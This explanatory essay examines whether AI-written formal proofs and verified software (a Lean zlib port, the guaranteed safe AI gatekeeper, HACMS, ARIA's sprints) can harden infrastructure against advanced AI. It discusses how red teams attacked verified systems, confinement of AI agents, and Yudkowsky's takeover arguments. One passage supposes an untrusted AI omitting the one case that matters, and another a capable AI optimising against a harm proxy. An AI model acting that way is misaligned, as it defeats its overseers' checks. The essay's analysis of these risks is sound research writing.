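AI can prove theorems about hostile input too. ImperialViolet describes a decompressor that its author wrote in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. The decompressor works through a table of numbered states. In each state it reads a few bits from the file and adds them to a base number to get the next state's number. The standard supplies three sample tables for testing, but the theorem covers every table the program can build. It shows, among other things, that the next state is always in the table whatever bits the file contains, so an attacker cannot use those bits to send the decompressor outside it. Several AI models could prove this in about 20 minutes, though they had to change the program to make it easier to reason about.

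A programmer then attacked the zlib port and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. They removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the attack wouldn't know the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent's 16 test programs ran the port more than 105 million times on malformed input and found no memory errors in the port's own code. This is due in large part to Lean, which prevents many such errors in any program, rather than to the round-trip theorem.

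They did find two bugs outside the proofs. The part of the port that opens ZIP archives had no theorems, and it crashed when a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes made it request more memory than the computer had. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime set aside *n* + 24. If a file's listed size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum was too large for the computer's 64-bit arithmetic and wrapped round to 23. The program could then write a practically unlimited number of bytes into a space meant for 23. Proofs in Lean assume that the runtime works, so none of them could have exposed this bug.

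### Turning intentions into specifications

Ammann writes in her 2026 plan for ARIA's programme that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools that help people state what they want and check it for mistakes, for example by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the round-trip theorem, such a tool might show people the program that compresses nothing and let them decide whether it is acceptable. Most people would spot the problem at once, even if they couldn't have written the missing requirement themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a similar method, in which an AI looks for cases where two candidate specifications disagree and people decide which is right. This works only if the search is thorough, because an untrusted AI could leave out the one case that matters.

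In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the developers of Lean propose that for some programs, a slow version that is obviously correct can serve as the specification, and the AI can prove that a fast version always gives the same answers. This would suit a decompressor, because somebody can write a slow one that follows the standard line by line. It doesn't help when nobody can write even the slow version.

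A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is such a case, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but people would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They also consider using an easily measured stand-in for harm, but one that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable AI is optimising against it. This resembles the difficulty Kosoy raised about the strawberry, because a machine-checked proof doesn't remove the need to say what counts as an undesirable effect.

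Some of the choices are also political. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann wants the people affected to take part in that decision. She cites a March 2026 paper by S. K. Lahiri whose title calls the formalisation of intent a "grand challenge". In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

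### Correct code for a broken scheme

Even a perfect specification can depend on a false assumption. A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can confirm who signed it and nobody without the key can forge a signature. A verified implementation comes with a proof that the program computes exactly what the scheme's designers wrote down, but that proof doesn't show that the scheme is secure. Cryptographers typically prove that forging a signature is infeasible if some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Nobody has proved that the problem is that hard for any practical scheme, and doing so would also settle P versus NP, a major open question in computer science. Cryptographers rely on the assumption because capable people have tried to solve the problem and failed.

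HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the report, according to PostQuantum.com.

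Nobody had deployed HAWK, but suppose a company had written verified code for it. After the announcement, the code would still have matched its specification and every proof would still have passed the checker, but forging a signature would have taken far less computation. To illustrate with round numbers that aren't HAWK's, suppose breaking a scheme takes 2¹²⁸ attempts. A million machines, each making a billion attempts a second, would need about ten million billion years. Halving the exponent, to 2⁶⁴ attempts, would reduce that to about five hours.

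Even then, the proofs would have had some value, because they would have shown that the fault was in the scheme, not the code. But the example raises a problem for the hardening plan, which relies on AI that is very good at mathematics. Such an AI may also be able to find a flaw in an assumption on which thousands of earlier proofs depend.

### Proofs about the physical world

The zlib theorem covers only what a program returns for a given input. Proving that a system won't flood a town or injure a patient requires a world model, which describes how the system affects the world around it. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that establishes how reliably the system meets the specification within the model. They require the model to cover every future effect that bears on safety and to err on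 the side of caution where it can't be exact.

Here is a toy example. A controller keeps the water in a tank near 50 centimetres. Every minute it corrects half of the difference between the actual level and 50, while customers' demand pushes the level up or down by as much as 10 centimetres. The specification requires the level to stay between 20 and 80. If *x* is the level now and *d* is the effect of demand, the world model is:

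next level = 50 + (*x* − 50)/2 + *d*, where *d* lies between −10 and 10

Suppose the level starts between 30 and 70, so it is at most 20 centimetres from the target. The controller cuts this distance to at most 10, and demand adds at most another 10, so a minute later the level is still between 30 and 70. The same argument applies to every later minute. These few lines of algebra cover infinitely many starting levels and patterns of demand. The range from 30 to 70 is a certificate, an object that may be hard to find but makes the proof easy to check. The model limits demand but doesn't assign probabilities to particular demands.

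Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A selection from their scales:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the proof holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Judges' overall impressions | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
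| Verifier | Improvised tests | An estimate that becomes exact with unlimited computing | A proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The zlib theorem is at the top of the first row because it needs no model of the world. Not needing one is a large part of why software is the easiest place to start.

For most physical systems nobody can prove that failure is impossible. The framework instead uses a proven upper bound on the probability that the system breaks its specification. This bound holds relative to the model, so people also have to allow for errors in the model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps within the model, then it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum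 is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, which is one reason to verify a system for a short period and then check it again. No proof supplies ε, so people have to estimate it from experience, much as they would estimate the failure rate of an unverified system.

### A bound compared with a test

Tests also give numerical evidence, but it is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is too generous, because a car that fails once every million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles. The result may also become outdated. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

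The gap is wider when somebody is trying to cause a failure. Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million. Ten thousand random test questions have about a 1% chance of including it, and the average failure rate looks negligible. But once an attacker finds the question, anyone can ask it and get the dangerous answer every time. In the first thesis for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple therefore asked for a limit on the probability of harm that holds separately for each of an infinite family of starting conditions. A proof can establish such a limit where an average over a finite sample cannot, but it covers only the conditions that somebody put in the family.

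### The gatekeeper

The first thesis also set out how AI itself could help to build such a guarantee. Balancing an electricity grid was one of the suggested uses. The gatekeeper design gives AI three jobs:

1. It helps engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, together with specifications of safety and of good performance. People audit both, because everything afterwards depends on them.
2. It searches for a proof that a controller meets the specifications within the model. A checker, itself formally verified, then decides whether the proof is valid.
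3. It trains the controller, a neural network, so that the proof is possible. An ordinary network may be too large and tangled for this, so the training might shrink it. When the verifier finds conditions under which the controller fails, the training adds those conditions to its examples.

Once the controller is running, it has a monitor and a backup, like the self-driving car described earlier. If a rise in demand moved the water tank's level by 12 centimetres, that would show that the model was wrong, and the backup would take over even if there had been no harm yet.

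The thesis gives an example specification that limits the probability of the controller harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that never acts would satisfy this limit, so the design also needs a specification of good performance.

The programme accepted weaker verification than the word "guarantee" suggests. By version 1.1 of the thesis, the programme included methods whose estimates become correct only as computing grows without limit, provided they also search for worst cases. Dalrymple and colleagues had ranked such methods just below the level needed for strong guarantees, because they don't show how much remains unchecked when the computation stops.

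ARIA cancelled the planned machine-learning part of its programme and moved that part's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann explains that it did so because AI was advancing faster than expected. ARIA still hopes to support controllers with monitors and backups.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world in symbols accurately enough to get strong guarantees against the most important threats. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but only to rule out software bugs. The proof didn't cover hardware faults, such as a bad transistor, or guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly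 a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation managed 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would first need to measure the body, and when a team at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he doubts that even human-level AGI would quickly solve the problems of modelling and measurement, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one such proposal would require something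 like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Steve Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), that he and Tegmark had never proposed to predict which DNA is harmful. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. That is far easier to prove, and it is a good defence of his paper with Tegmark, though the board must still judge each new sequence by ordinary scientific means. It doesn't answer Dickson's criticism of Dalrymple and colleagues, who do describe an AI that checks whether the risk from a given sequence is below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

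Ammann replied that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, it can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. If the real temperature never exceeds that bound, every proof that relies on the bound holds. The water tank works the same way, because nobody has to predict demand.

Limits that are both true and tight enough to be useful are hard to find. If demand could shift the tank's level by 40 centimetres instead of 10, nobody could prove that this controller keeps the level between 20 and 80. Hatfield-Dodds, who was offered co-authorship of the framework paper, considers it "risible" that anyone could find useful limits of this kind for the problems in question. Another commenter asked how to write them for human psychology, to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. A cautious model would have to allow that a person might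 do almost anything after a conversation, so almost nothing could be proved from it. Ammann's reply is convincing for machinery with known tolerances, but nobody in the exchange showed how it would work for human behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue instead that a good enough world model must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity must be able to predict the world. But the defenders' model must cover every plan, not just one that works for an attacker. The AI's knowledge might also sit in a network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a model at least puts them in writing where others can challenge them.

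Hatfield-Dodds also objected that a monitor would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. The objection does suggest that "guaranteed" is a misleading name, as one researcher who works on the approach conceded in the same discussion. Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole proposal "vaporware", which was harsh for a paper less than a year old, but ARIA's change of course means that its programme won't test the full gatekeeper design as first planned.

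Dickson raises another problem, which applies even if the model is perfect. A buyer who receives a DNA synthesiser with a valid proof cannot easily check that the machine matches the one the proof describes and has no hidden wiring or manufacturing fault. The same is true for a chatbot on a distant server. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous inspections. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and hopes to adapt methods from cryptography and supply-chain security.

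The two sides disagree much less about software. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile in power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of having AI write verified code, though he denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. ARIA has moved towards the part of the plan that critics already accept by starting with cybersecurity.

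## Verified software as a means of hardening infrastructure

Verified code can protect the power plants and water treatment works where Dickson expects it to be worthwhile only once an operator installs it. Before that, somebody must choose a program that matters and write down what it has to do and what an attacker might try. AI can then search for the code and the proof. Once a checker accepts the proof, people should still test the program by attacking it, in case the specification left something out.

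Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid lets its engineers log in from home to the network that controls the substations. A bug in the login software could let an attacker cut power to a city. Much of the equipment behind the login is decades old, and the company can't switch it off long enough to replace it. But all the remote traffic passes through one gateway, which the company could replace in a night.

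### Choosing a component and stating its job

The gateway is a good choice because a small amount of correct code protects a large amount of doubtful code. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, doubt that anyone will ever verify all software to the highest standard, and argue that most software doesn't need it. They would start with programs that others depend on, such as compilers, cryptographic code and the cores of operating systems.

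Ammann similarly used ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026 to ask for components that sit at choke-points, protect many other systems and could realistically be adopted. She was interested in critical infrastructure and also in the systems that run AI models, where intruders could steal a copy of a model.

One of the call's example targets, a separate control program for WireGuard, would suit the grid company. WireGuard is a widely used program that makes encrypted connections between devices. The control program decides which devices may connect to which, hands out keys and cuts off a device when, for example, an engineer leaves the company. The specification requires that a device can learn about and reach only the machines that company policy allows, even when devices join, change keys or lose access. The threat model includes an attacker who tampers with the control program's messages,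 tries to enrol their own device, or has taken over a legitimate device and uses out-of-date settings to reach others.

The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption and the system that identifies users both work correctly. If a thief stole an engineer's laptop and password, the gateway would work as specified and still let the thief reach everything the engineer could. The call also excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, misconfigured systems or supply-chain tampering. It estimates that the remaining, purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave more than half of the cost for other defences to prevent.

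Some components are hard to verify because nobody has written down precisely what their code means. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical obstacles, gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language still common in banks and governments. Each supplier extended it differently, and a 1990s attempt to define it mathematically covered only "40% of COBOL". Programs that do several things at once are also hard to verify. According to Ammann, processor manuals are another problem because they describe the hardware in hundreds of pages of sometimes ambiguous prose.

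Specifications can also contain errors. The essay cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon. To specify old software, someone first has to work out what it is supposed to do, often long after its developers have left.

### HACMS: the whole chain by hand

The best evidence that the chain can work comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers were showing at the time how easily an outsider could take over a vehicle. In 2011, one group made a song file that played normally on a computer but ran their code on a car's CD player, from which they could replace the software in the rest of the car. In 2015, two others disabled a Jeep's transmission while a reporter was driving it on a highway, which led to the recall of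 1.4 million vehicles.

HACMS paired an open vehicle, which every researcher could study, with a restricted one to which the methods would later be applied. The open aircraft was a small quadcopter, and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The programme also had ground vehicles.

A red team of professional attackers tested the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. They had six weeks for each assessment, with access to the source code and all the design documents, but they had to attack remotely. DARPA chose this restriction because one remote attack can hit many vehicles at once. DARPA also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

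In the first assessment, the red team found serious flaws in every vehicle. They commanded the quadcopter in mid-flight to ignore its operator's signals, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports that the attackers could also have crashed the original helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

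The developers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors. The new code included about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. The developers proved that it had no memory errors, that it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. They finished in 16 months partly because they did not prove the whole flight program correct. The new version also lacked some of the old one's functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation. After six weeks, the red team had not broken into the new version.

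The second phase was more realistic, because few operators can replace all their software. The developers added a camera program running on Linux, an unverified operating system, and isolated it from the critical software with seL4, a verified microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which other programs it can send messages to. This time the red team had full control of the Linux part from the start. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not break out of the Linux part or disturb the flight.

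Boeing applied the same idea to its helicopter in four steps, which Klein and colleagues describe in simplified form:

1. Engineers put all the old mission software, including Linux, inside a virtual machine running on seL4. This step alone adds no security.
2. They split the software into several virtual machines that could exchange only the messages they needed.
3. They rewrote the most important parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux.
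4. They worked out what an attacker could still do after taking over each part.

Boeing's own engineers, who were not specialists in proof, did most of this work. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems but didn't affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

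Most of the helicopter's security came from isolating its components from one another. The component that handled network traffic was ordinary unverified code, but an attacker who captured it could only add or alter packets, and encryption prevented them from using those packets to command the helicopter. The final step from the proofs about seL4 to the safety of the whole helicopter remained an informal argument. Klein and colleagues also admit that the method brings less benefit when safety depends on the detailed behaviour of large components. Keeping the camera program away from the controls, for example, doesn't show that the control program steers well.

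Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that expert red teams could not break the HACMS flight software. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but it also records vulnerabilities that remained at the end. One aircraft left the area its software was supposed to keep it in because the specification didn't match what people wanted. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its developers had modelled its braking badly. There were also weaknesses in communications, much of which DARPA had left out of scope, and some non-expert users thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

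The braking fault supports Dickson's view that the model of the physical world is the weak point. HACMS still shows that verified software can withstand skilled attackers who know everything about it, at least when its main purpose is to keep intruders out.

### What a proof used to cost

Proofs of this quality took an enormous amount of labor. Ammann estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or 344 lines per person-year. At that rate a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, so a team of a hundred would need 29 years. Few such teams were probably available, since one study estimated in 2006 that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

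The rate somewhat overstates the work a second project would need. Fisher and colleagues divide the work on seL4 into two person-years of design and programming, 11 of proof, and nine of research and improvements to the tools, which others can now reuse. If we count only the proof and round the kernel to 10,000 lines, verifying a million lines would take about 1,100 person-years.

CompCert, a verified compiler, is the other famous case. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Ammann gives its cost as six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof, while Fisher and colleagues give three person-years and 42,000 lines of program and proof together, probably for an earlier version. Their figures for some of the systems verified by 2017 show how small most of them were:

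| System | Size in lines | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | Messages about 10% slower than in an unverified rival |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 in all | 3 | Output 12% slower than from a common compiler at a standard setting |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 in all | Under 5 | 80% of a simple unverified file system |
| CertiKOS hypervisor, which runs virtual machines | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twofold slowdown on most tests |
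| Quark web browser | 5,500 in all | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

Multiplying up from seL4 assumes that the cost per line stays the same as programs grow. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that it rises. In the limited data available, effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification. Specifications grow roughly in proportion to the code. If *n* is the number of lines, and seL4 took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, this gives:

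effort in person-years = 20 × (*n* / 10,000)²

A million lines would then take 200,000 person-years, and the 40 million lines of Linux would take 320 million.

But the formula rests on very little evidence, and seL4 is an unusual program. Its parts depend so heavily on each other that engineers can't easily verify them one at a time. CompCert is a series of more than ten passes, each with its own proof, and Fisher and colleagues think this partly explains why it took less effort. If engineers could divide a million-line system into 100 parts of 10,000 lines, with simple connections between them, the squared formula would give only 100 × 20, or 2,000 person-years, plus the work of verifying the connections. The isolation between components that contained attackers in HACMS would also reduce the effort of proving the software correct.

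### What AI changes

The success rates that Tegmark reported, from 82% in Dafny to 27% in Lean, come from a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked general-purpose AI models to write a program and a proof for each. Ammann reports that the models received only the specification. The languages probably explain part of the gap, because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically. The scores are from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

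A score like 82% isn't enough to tell how much of a large system an AI could verify, because that also depends on why the other attempts fail. Suppose a system has 100 components to verify. If failures are random, the AI can retry each one until the checker accepts a proof, which would take about 122 attempts in all. If it fails on the same 18 components every time, people have to prove those themselves or redesign the system to avoid them.

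Most benchmark tasks are also much simpler than real infrastructure. *Metron*, a project of Galois, the company that created Ivory, argues that existing tests rely too much on textbook examples and pass-or-fail scoring. They miss how real programs interact with an operating system or do several things at once. Galois and two partners are building a benchmark from industrial systems, and will keep the problems private so that AI models can't have memorised the answers. They also want to record where an attempt goes wrong, which would help distinguish the two kinds of failure.

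AI can write programs as large as seL4. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology tools by itself, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks. The test did not include the kind of proofs that made seL4 expensive.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicted that AI would make verification three to ten times faster over the following few years, unless a major effort achieved more. By its formula, verifying 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even with a tenfold speedup, or five years for a team of 40. It therefore advised funders who wanted less risk to choose widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines.

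One program on its list was zlib, with 55,000 lines, for which the formula gives about 600 person-years by hand and 60 with a tenfold gain. Claude's port of zlib to Lean, which needed very little human guidance, suggests that these estimates are far too high for some kinds of work. The port's theorem was much weaker than seL4's, and Claude wrote a new program instead of verifying the old one. But Fisher and colleagues recommend writing a new program, since developers who write a program and its proof together can choose a design that makes the proof easier. AI makes this approach more attractive because rewriting an old program used to be expensive in itself.

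A computer checks the finished proof mechanically, so this step has stalled least. But a proof about source code doesn't rule out errors introduced at lower levels, such as by the compiler. By 2011, researchers testing compilers with random programs had found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a partly verified compiler. The CompCert bugs were in parts that its proof left out or assumed to be correct. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no case where the verified parts produced wrong code.

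The developers of seL4 extended their proof from the source code to the instructions the processor runs, but Klein and colleagues report this for only one family of processors. Ammann wants proofs to go further, through the processor's instruction set to the design of its circuits, because attackers will move to whatever layer remains unverified.

### Finding and patching flaws instead

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws in the software they already have. This needs no specification or rewriting, and it works on programs far too large to verify. Ammann cites an Anthropic model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Another model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

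DARPA tested the approach in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on access to AI models. The scored part used 48 challenges based on real open-source projects. The organisers had added 63 vulnerabilities to these projects, most of them new so that the AI models couldn't have seen them before. A working patch earned up to six points and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two, because patches help developers more.

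The scoring penalized mistakes lightly, so a system lost only 6% of its score on a challenge if half of its submissions were wrong. That error rate would be a much bigger problem for a volunteer who maintains a program in their spare time, since they would have to investigate the false reports as well as the real ones.

The finalists then searched software already in use. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid them $830,000 in prizes for these finds, or $10,000 per vulnerability. Even with computing costs added, that is cheap compared with a proof that takes several person-years.

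Repair is the slowest step in securing software. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes a standing backlog of known patches that defenders have not yet installed, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaws. She warns that many AI agents searching at once could, for a while, find flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Once a maintainer has a fix, every organisation that uses the program must install it, and a grid company may have to wait months to restart its equipment.

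Ammann argues that better tools for finding flaws help attackers and defenders about equally, but only defenders have to distribute fixes. She adds that nobody knows how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the defender and the attacker each find 90% of them independently. The defender misses 100, the attacker finds 90 of those, and one may be enough for an attack. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws. This favours whoever searches first, though a defender who does so must still install the fixes in time.

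A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those that neither attackers nor defenders have found. Operators have to wait for the same maintenance windows to install verified components as they do to install patches, but afterwards they shouldn't need further patches for the flaws that the proof excludes. Until then, only finding and patching flaws can improve the security of the millions of lines of code already in use. The two methods also work well together, and Fisher and colleagues advise developers to remove obvious bugs by testing before they attempt a proof.

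### ARIA's eight-week sprints

ARIA is now testing whether AI can make proof practical for software that matters. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had the original idea for HACMS, and the cybersecurity call uses that programme as its main evidence that the approach can work. The new projects move much faster, though. HACMS gave its developers 18 months for each phase, while ARIA's teams work in eight-week sprints:

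- For six weeks, a team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification.
- For one week, an independent red team attacks it and writes a report.
- In the last week, the developers study the report and choose the next target with ARIA.

The short cycle lets teams attempt harder targets as AI improves. For SSH, the program administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers, the call suggests that a team first verify the code that reads incoming messages and handles logins. The team could then verify the code that carries several connections at once, and finally a complete server that could replace the existing one. SSH has a simple and severe threat model because an attacker anywhere on the internet can send it any bytes.

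ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and up to £200,000 of computing per sprint on average. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. The teams keep ownership of the software, but if they take no steps towards using or selling it within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA can require them to release it or give the commercial rights to someone else.

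ARIA's red team has only one week to attack several components at once, whereas the HACMS red team had six weeks. It may get more done in a week than the HACMS team did, because its members can watch the developers' work throughout the sprint and ARIA expects them to use AI heavily. Still, a week without a successful attack is weak evidence that the software would withstand a patient opponent, and the red team may contribute more by finding gaps in the specifications.

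In the call, ARIA offered £20 million and planned to fund three to six teams of developers. It has since given £22 million to eight projects. According to Ammann's programme, their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to software for confining AI agents. Confinement software is relevant to both plans for surviving advanced AI, because each needs a way to keep a powerful system within its limits while people use it.

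The call set the start date at 1 September 2026, so a team that began on time would have finished its first sprint in late October. ARIA planned an interim review after three sprints, around February 2027, and the programme runs until the end of November 2027. The reviews should show how many lines a small team can verify in six weeks, which would be a much better basis for forecasts than the old figures for seL4.

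### Getting it installed

Good verified software has often been little used. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting web traffic, but few people adopted it, and the unverified OpenSSL remained popular. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes this partly to miTLS's different interface, which would require developers to rewrite their own software to use it. CompCert and seL4 are also confined to a few safety-critical uses.

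Verified code is also often a little slower, because each shortcut that makes a program faster needs its own proof. Every new feature may break an existing proof. When Firefox's developers wanted to use a verified cryptography library, they had trouble with generated code that didn't follow their conventions for layout and naming. AI should help with all of these obstacles, since it can rewrite code to fit an existing system and repair proofs after a change.

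It will do less to win over cautious customers. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the company that came third in DARPA's challenge, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't see how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were good enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. Theori was only offering to look for flaws, and an operator has more reason to hesitate over replacing the gateway to its control network. Trail of Bits, which came second, has done better working with the US health department on medical devices, where hospitals and manufacturers cooperated on the fixes.

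The people who fund or carry out verification are also often not the ones who benefit. If volunteers verify a free library, every company that uses it becomes safer without sharing the work. Fisher and colleagues suggest that verification could become a good investment if companies in some industries had to pay for the damage their faulty software causes. They also hoped that the US military would start requiring proofs from its suppliers, who could then use the same skills to make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the success of HACMS did lead Congress to add a clause to a defence act, but the clause only told the Pentagon to study such methods.

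## Whether checked outputs and hardened systems could end the danger

If every power company, bank and hospital installed verified software, attackers would have a much harder time, but any developer with enough chips could still build a dangerous AGI. For this reason, Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, that no plan built on weak but safe AI can end the acute risk period. His standard for a plan is well short of certainty. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

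### Acts that are both safe and sufficient

Yudkowsky's argument against relying on weak systems has four premises:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AGI that could destroy the world, others can too, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that five more would catch up within two years.
2. A safe AI in one laboratory doesn't stop the others, so somebody has to do something that does.
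3. People can't do this by themselves, or they could do it now without waiting for AI.
4. An AI that can do it, against developers who don't want to be stopped, is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it.

He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to end the danger.

He is probably right that others would catch up. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academics access to a powerful language model, somebody leaked it within a week.

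He is less convincing about why people need AI. He assumes that they lack some piece of knowledge, but the main obstacle to verified software such as seL4 was labour. An AI that does the same work far more cheaply makes new things possible, even if it has no ideas that a human expert couldn't have had. This gap in his argument doesn't make the hardening plan work, because verified software doesn't stop anyone from building AGI.

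Supporters of hardening can also argue that no single act has to stop every developer. If the world is hard enough to attack, a dangerous AGI might exist somewhere without being able to kill everyone. Critch's proposed pivotal process likewise divides the work among many institutions.

How much protection partial defences give depends on whether an attacker must get past all of them or only one. Suppose someone planning a biological attack has to design a virus, get its DNA made and then spread it, and the defences at each stage independently stop four attempts in five. Only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attacks succeed. Now suppose the attacker has three independent ways to cause a catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If one way is completely open, strengthening defences against the other two achieves nothing. *AI offense defense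 balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because defenders must secure many weak points and an attacker needs only one.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A valid proof that closes one stage completely would keep the chance at zero however often the attacker tried, so proofs are preferable where people can get them. But defenders would still have to find every route, and Yudkowsky would say that a superintelligence will think of one they missed.

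### Outputs that are both checkable and decisive

Another way to use a dangerous AI safely would be to inspect its plans before carrying them out. Yudkowsky argues that this can't work either:

1. A decisive plan from an AGI works because the AGI has figured out something about the world that people don't know.
2. The plan's effects pass through the real world, which people understand only in part.
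3. If people could foresee all of the effects, the AGI would have to be weaker than they are in that subject.

So people cannot tell whether a decisive plan is safe until they have used it. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who could examine every part of an air conditioner's design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they don't know the physics.

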